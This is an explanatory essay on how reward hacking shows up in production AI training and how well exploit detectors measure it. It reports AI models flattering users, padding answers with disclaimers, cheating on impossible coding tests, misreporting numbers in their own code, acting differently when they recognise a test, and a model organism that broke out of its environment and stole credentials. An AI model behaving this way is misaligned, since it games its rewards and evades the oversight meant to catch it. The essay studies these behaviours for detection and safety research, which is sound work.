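### Exploits that companies have reported

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT made the model flatter users, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

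The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it released the update because of the positive signals from users. It began withdrawing the update three days later.

Anthropic caught its best-documented case of reward exploitation during training. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also added excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic returned to a version of the model from before the behavior appeared, discarding three days of training, and changed the training environments (the tasks, with their tools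 and scoring rules).

An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, also tended to exploit its rewards, and Anthropic didn't notice until late in training. In April 2026 the company stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month to overhaul them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems including exploitable rewards, broken tasks and configuration errors. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training longer. A false positive rate based on those reviewers' verdicts would have been too high.

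| Case | How the company found it | Did people prefer it at first? |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery in GPT-4o | Monitoring after release, although some testers had been uneasy before | Apparently, in a trial with a small group of users |
| Notes to a reviewer and surplus disclaimers in Claude Mythos Preview | Signs during the training run | Not reported |
| Reward hacking in Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Late in training | Not reported |
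| Flawed environments at Anthropic | Automated monitors and a full review | Not reported, but reviewers dismissed some correct flags |

System cards, the reports that companies publish alongside new models, contain more numbers, but most come from tests run separately from training. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview covers behavior during training in one section and reward hacking evaluations in another. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of that card, reports that in the evaluations the model cheated on impossible coding problems 37.5% of the time, or 20.0% when the prompt discouraged cheating.

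OpenAI built a similar test after a real security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that, on difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable across settings.

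We can't use these rates to estimate how often exploits occur in a training run, because the test tasks were chosen to elicit exploits. Impossible tasks are also poorly suited to measuring false positives. Every apparent success on them is an exploit, so there are no correct solutions for a detector to flag by mistake.

### How they compare with the exploits in the tests

Some exploits in the test setups resemble those reported in production training. The surplus disclaimers in Claude Mythos Preview are a kind of padding, which the InfoRM and energy-loss studies looked for. The problems in *Reward Hacking*'s summary include deleting failing tests and inventing input data, much like the cheating in the coding benchmarks. But none of these company accounts includes the long repetitions or needless refusals that made up much of the InfoRM evidence. A detector's error rate on those faults may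 be a poor guide to its error rate in a current production run.

Production exploits can also be harder to recognize. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, describes checking outputs from Claude Fable 5.2 that an automated grader had marked as cheating. The grader seemed at first to have a bug, but a closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code, which hid a material difference in what its solution did. The flags were correct, but a reviewer who stopped after the first reading would have counted them as false positives. Exploits can also be hard to detect from standard performance measures, which some exploits in the experiments in *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* preserved or even improved while raising the reward.

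The policies in production are far more capable than most of those in the tests. In one early comparison, Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters overoptimized by about the same amount. But they did not expect their experiments to capture deliberate manipulation of the reward model, because their policies were too weak for it, and they warned that their formulas might stop holding once policies became strong enough.

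There is now some evidence of that ability. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents that made opposite claims about what the grader rewarded. Both sets of documents also said that another party, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, wanted the reverse. The later versions more often did what the documents said the grader rewarded.

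A small policy usually finds an exploit by chance and earns a reward for it. A policy that acts on its beliefs about the grader could change its exploit when the grader changes, so a flag that worked on the old exploit might miss the new one. But Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can also exploit rewards through a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without considering the grader. Both kinds of exploit could occur in the same run.

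### How common exploits are in production

How often exploits occur is hardest to compare, because none of these companies has published what share of its training outputs are exploits. Anthropic's figure of more than 10% is a share of environments, and it includes broken tasks that models may never have exploited.

A made-up example shows how far apart the two rates can be. Suppose 5% of environments have an exploitable reward, and the policy exploits it in 20% of its outputs there. Exploits then make up 1% of all outputs. If the detector from the earlier examples catches 80% of exploits and flags 5% of everything else, 86% of its flags would be false positives. By comparison, exploits made up 17.1% of cases in the language-model tests with expert labels.

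When exploits in production are concentrated in certain environments, a developer can also find those environments by comparing flag rates, which isn't possible in tests with scattered exploits. In this example, the detector flags 20% of outputs in the exploitable environments and 5% in the others. With a few hundred outputs from each environment, a developer could tell the two groups apart fairly reliably, even though most individual flags are wrong. This comparison would work less well for a distance flag, because its false positives could also cluster in the environments where the policy has improved most.

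The most serious failures can be extremely rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, as it had during some cybersecurity evaluations. A first scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found four incidents, covering seven runs. These were not reward exploits in the sense used here, but they illustrate the problem of detecting rare failures. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 481,000 transcripts in a set this large.

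### When an exploit works on people

The GPT-4o update is the hardest kind of case for measuring false positives. If a detector had flagged its flattering answers before release, and OpenAI had asked users to compare each one with the previous model's answer, the users would probably have preferred many of the flagged answers. Those flags would have counted as false positives, even though they were correct: OpenAI later withdrew the update because of its flattering answers. The same error can occur when a language-model judge prefers padded answers.

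Gao and colleagues' setup leaves out any such gap between the labels and what people want, because the same gold model is used to label the data and to judge the final results. The test therefore never includes an exploit that the gold model wrongly scores highly but that is still recorded as an exploit.

Adding more human raters can make this error worse, because a majority vote reduces errors only when each rater is more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose a detector flags 100 answers, of which 60 are flattering exploits and 40 are real improvements. Raters recognise all the improvements, but each rater has a 60% chance of preferring a flattering answer to the plain one. With one rater per answer, 36 of the exploits count as improvements, so the false discovery rate appears to be 76% when it is really 40%. With a majority vote of eleven independent raters, the flattering answer wins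 about 75% of the time, and the apparent rate rises to 85%.

Combining human labels with model labels doesn't help either, because that method treats the human labels as correct. Nor does retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons. If a developer splits a run of total distance *d* into *k* equal rounds and retrains the reward model for each, Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning predicts that the final gold reward will rise by

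$$\beta\,d\,\log k.$$

This assumes that each round follows the same curve and that the distances add up. But the gold reward here is whatever the labelers prefer. If they prefer flattery, training with a more accurate reward model will make the policy better at flattering them.

A developer needs a gold standard that doesn't depend on the rater's immediate reaction. OpenAI already had one in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy. By that standard, a detector is right to flag a flattering answer even if the user liked it. But a list of known faults only covers those that someone has thought of. OpenAI now plans to let expert judgement block a release even when user trials look good, which could catch faults that no one has written down. In this case, though, the experts had only a vague sense that something was wrong, which would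 be hard to turn into labels for single answers.

### The dispute over models that mislead people

The evidence on how often ordinary training produces such exploits is disputed. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (ICLR 2025) reported that RLHF made models better at convincing human evaluators but no better at the tasks themselves, which were answering questions about long stories and solving programming problems. The researchers described this effect as an unintended result of standard training. If that is right, human labels may be least reliable on the outputs that are most important to detect.

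Critics who examined the paper's code argued that errors in the setup had made exploitation likely. In the story task, the policy received only about the first 480 tokens of each story. The critics used GPT-4o to check the shortened stories and found that about 87% lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received the question, two possible answers and the policy's argument, but not the story, so it could reward a persuasive argument without being able to check it. In the programming task, the setup cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

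The critics first reproduced the original pattern, in which the proxy reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full stories, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose to about 70%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model and prompts, accuracy stayed near chance and no longer fell as the proxy reward rose. The missing text can't fully explain the original decline, and the critics did not establish whether the new model or the new prompts stopped it.

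The original researchers replied that flawed supervision was part of the design, and that they had neither prompted the model to deceive nor explicitly rewarded it for deceiving. They argued that people with limited time can't check a long article either, and that popular training software often shortens inputs. They stood by their claim but accepted that people could disagree about where unintended behavior begins.

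The failed replication covered only the story task with a general-purpose reward model, and the critics did not repeat the study with human evaluators. They also accept that training on human approval can teach models to mislead, and that training on user feedback has done so in production. The original experiment still shows that a policy can learn to convince people who cannot check it, but after the replication it is weak evidence of how often this happens in well-run training.

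The main problem with testing detectors on the original setup is that training produces many persuasive guesses and few real improvements, because a policy that can't see the relevant part of the story can't learn to answer well. A detector tested on those outputs would appear to produce few false positives, because there would be almost no good outputs for it to flag by mistake.

### Models built to exploit their rewards

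Some researchers build models with known exploits to check what a detector or an auditor finds. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes the one closest to production, a large Claude model trained on 80 of Anthropic's production environments that the company knew to be exploitable. Qi, Wright and colleagues consider the result a plausible proxy for a training run without protections. In simulations, the model broke out of its restricted environment and stole credentials to get an answer key, but it appeared well behaved in evaluations without a clear grader.

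This model combines real flaws with a capable policy, but exploits are much more common in its training than in a normal run because every environment was exploitable. Its outputs could supply the exploits for a test of a label-free detector. The harmless examples would have to come from elsewhere, preferably from a well-behaved policy that had improved a lot on the same kinds of task.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues used invented flaws instead. They wrote a list of 52 fictional biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a model on artificial documents that described the biases as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also began to exploit the other five, which the later training had not rewarded. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model, and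 the three with access to it and its training data succeeded.

The researchers know which behaviors they planted, but, as with other lists of exploits, a planted behavior can appear in a good answer. They measure how often answers apply a bias, out of those in which it could apply. Any recipe with chocolate counts as applying the bias, including one for a chocolate cake. If these labels were used to test a detector, flagging the cake recipe would count as correct.

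Marks and colleagues also note that they trained the model to hide its objective, which may be unrealistic. They add that a small part of the training data contained explicit information about the biases, which may have made that information too easy to find. In a real run, a bias may come from faint patterns spread over many examples.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model with Llama 3.3 70B. They argue that the scenario is realistic because biases in reward models contribute to sycophancy in leading models. They also found a pattern of internal activity that appeared whenever the model exploited one of several quite different biases. The pattern looks promising as a flag for exploits, but it could wrongly mark good answers about chemistry, because in the original Llama model it appeared mostly on technical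 and scientific text, including chemistry terms.

EleutherAI, a research group, tested an early-warning method for exploits in code. The method inserts the beginning of reasoning that leads toward an exploit and estimates how likely the model would be to reach the exploit without the insertion. Trends in this estimate early in training perfectly separated 6 cases in which exploits later became common from 10 in which they didn't. But 8 of those 10 came from models not trained to exploit anything, so only the other two tested whether the method would give false alarms about a model that was learning other exploits.

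EleutherAI also trained the exploiting model on examples of exploits instead of letting it discover them through reinforcement learning. The group cautions that the warning needs testing in actual reinforcement learning runs, where the exploits are unpredictable. Its data suggest that early exploits differ from later ones. In 62.5% of exploits at one early stage, the model's reasoning did not mention cheating or similar ideas, compared with 16.7% later. A detector that learned from deliberate exploits could therefore miss the accidental ones that come first.

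### How realistic audits look to the model

A capable model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measures how easily a model can distinguish real use from audits by Petri, a tool in which one language model invents a situation to test another. A judge model sees one transcript of each kind and tries to pick out the audit. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks wrongly, which would be about 50% if it couldn't tell them apart.

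The audits asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fix a program with an impossible test, without changing the test. When Petri generated all the materials, the realism win rate averaged 4.6%. It rose to 32.8% when Petri could use real system prompts, tool definitions and code. Sonnet 4.5's rate of reward hacking did not change significantly between the two setups.

The result is encouraging, but each comparison used only 25 or 30 real transcripts, and one of the two sets came entirely from the first author's coding sessions. Better materials also can't make an implausible task look normal. In a scenario about a model facing shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero with real materials alone and reached 19.3% only after the researchers also rewrote the scenario.

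Newer models may react more strongly to signs of a test. In an environment designed to tempt models to cheat, peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark. For the older Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%). This was a quick experiment in one environment, and peralice describes it as tentative.

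A change of that size would greatly affect a detector's apparent accuracy. With the same error rates as before, 11% of the example detector's flags would be wrong at a 34% base rate, compared with 45% at a 7% base rate. The detection rate might change too, since a model that suspects a test may avoid only the obvious exploits.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, draws attention to a figure in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity and had a judge model score each audit transcript. In 43% of transcripts, the judge found that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figure for three other recent Claude models was between 32% and 36%. cheema's complaint is that the card gives little or no estimate of how the model's behavior changed. Without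 that, we can't tell whether exploit rates from such audits are too low, or by how much.

### Which error rates could carry over

Artificial tests have advantages despite these problems. Højmark and colleagues could not know how strongly a production model was seeking reward, so they checked their measure on models they had trained to favor a particular party. Researchers can also repeat an artificial run with one change, as the critics did in the dispute over misleading people, and can collect far more labels when a model produces them. A detector that fails even when the exploits are known and common is unlikely to do better in production.

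Test setups may not resemble production training because researchers choose the exploits, the harmless examples and their proportions, all of which affect the error rates. Collections of natural exploits help with the choice of exploits. METR's *MALT* (2025) contains reward hacks that models produced without prompting, hacks that researchers prompted, and runs that reviewers confirmed as harmless. Comparing a detector's results on the two kinds of hack can show how much prompted examples overstate its abilities, although these hacks come from evaluations, not from training.

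Some error rates depend on these choices more than others.

| Result of an artificial test | Could it apply to a production run? |
|---|---|
| False positive rate on ordinary SFT answers | Yes, after a check on the production SFT model and prompts |
| False positive rate on real improvements | Only if the improvements are of a similar kind and equally unusual |
| Detection rate for a particular exploit | Possibly, for the same exploit and a policy of similar ability |
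| Detection rate for exploits in general | No, because the mix of exploits differs |
| Precision and false discovery rate | No, because they also depend on the base rate |
| Which of two detectors is better | Sometimes, but the order can reverse when the exploits change |

A developer can put an upper bound on the overall false positive rate in production without labeling anything, if exploits are fairly rare. If a flag marks a share *F* of all outputs and exploits make up a share *b* of all outputs, the false positive rate is at most *F*/(1 − *b*). For example, if the flag marks 3% of all outputs and at most 10% of all outputs are exploits, the rate is at most 3.3%.

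That limit doesn't show how many flagged outputs are improvements. Measuring that still requires comparing them with the SFT model's answers. If raters compared a random sample of 300 flagged outputs, the margin of error would be at most about 6 percentage points. This doesn't include error from raters who prefer the exploit, as users apparently did with GPT-4o.
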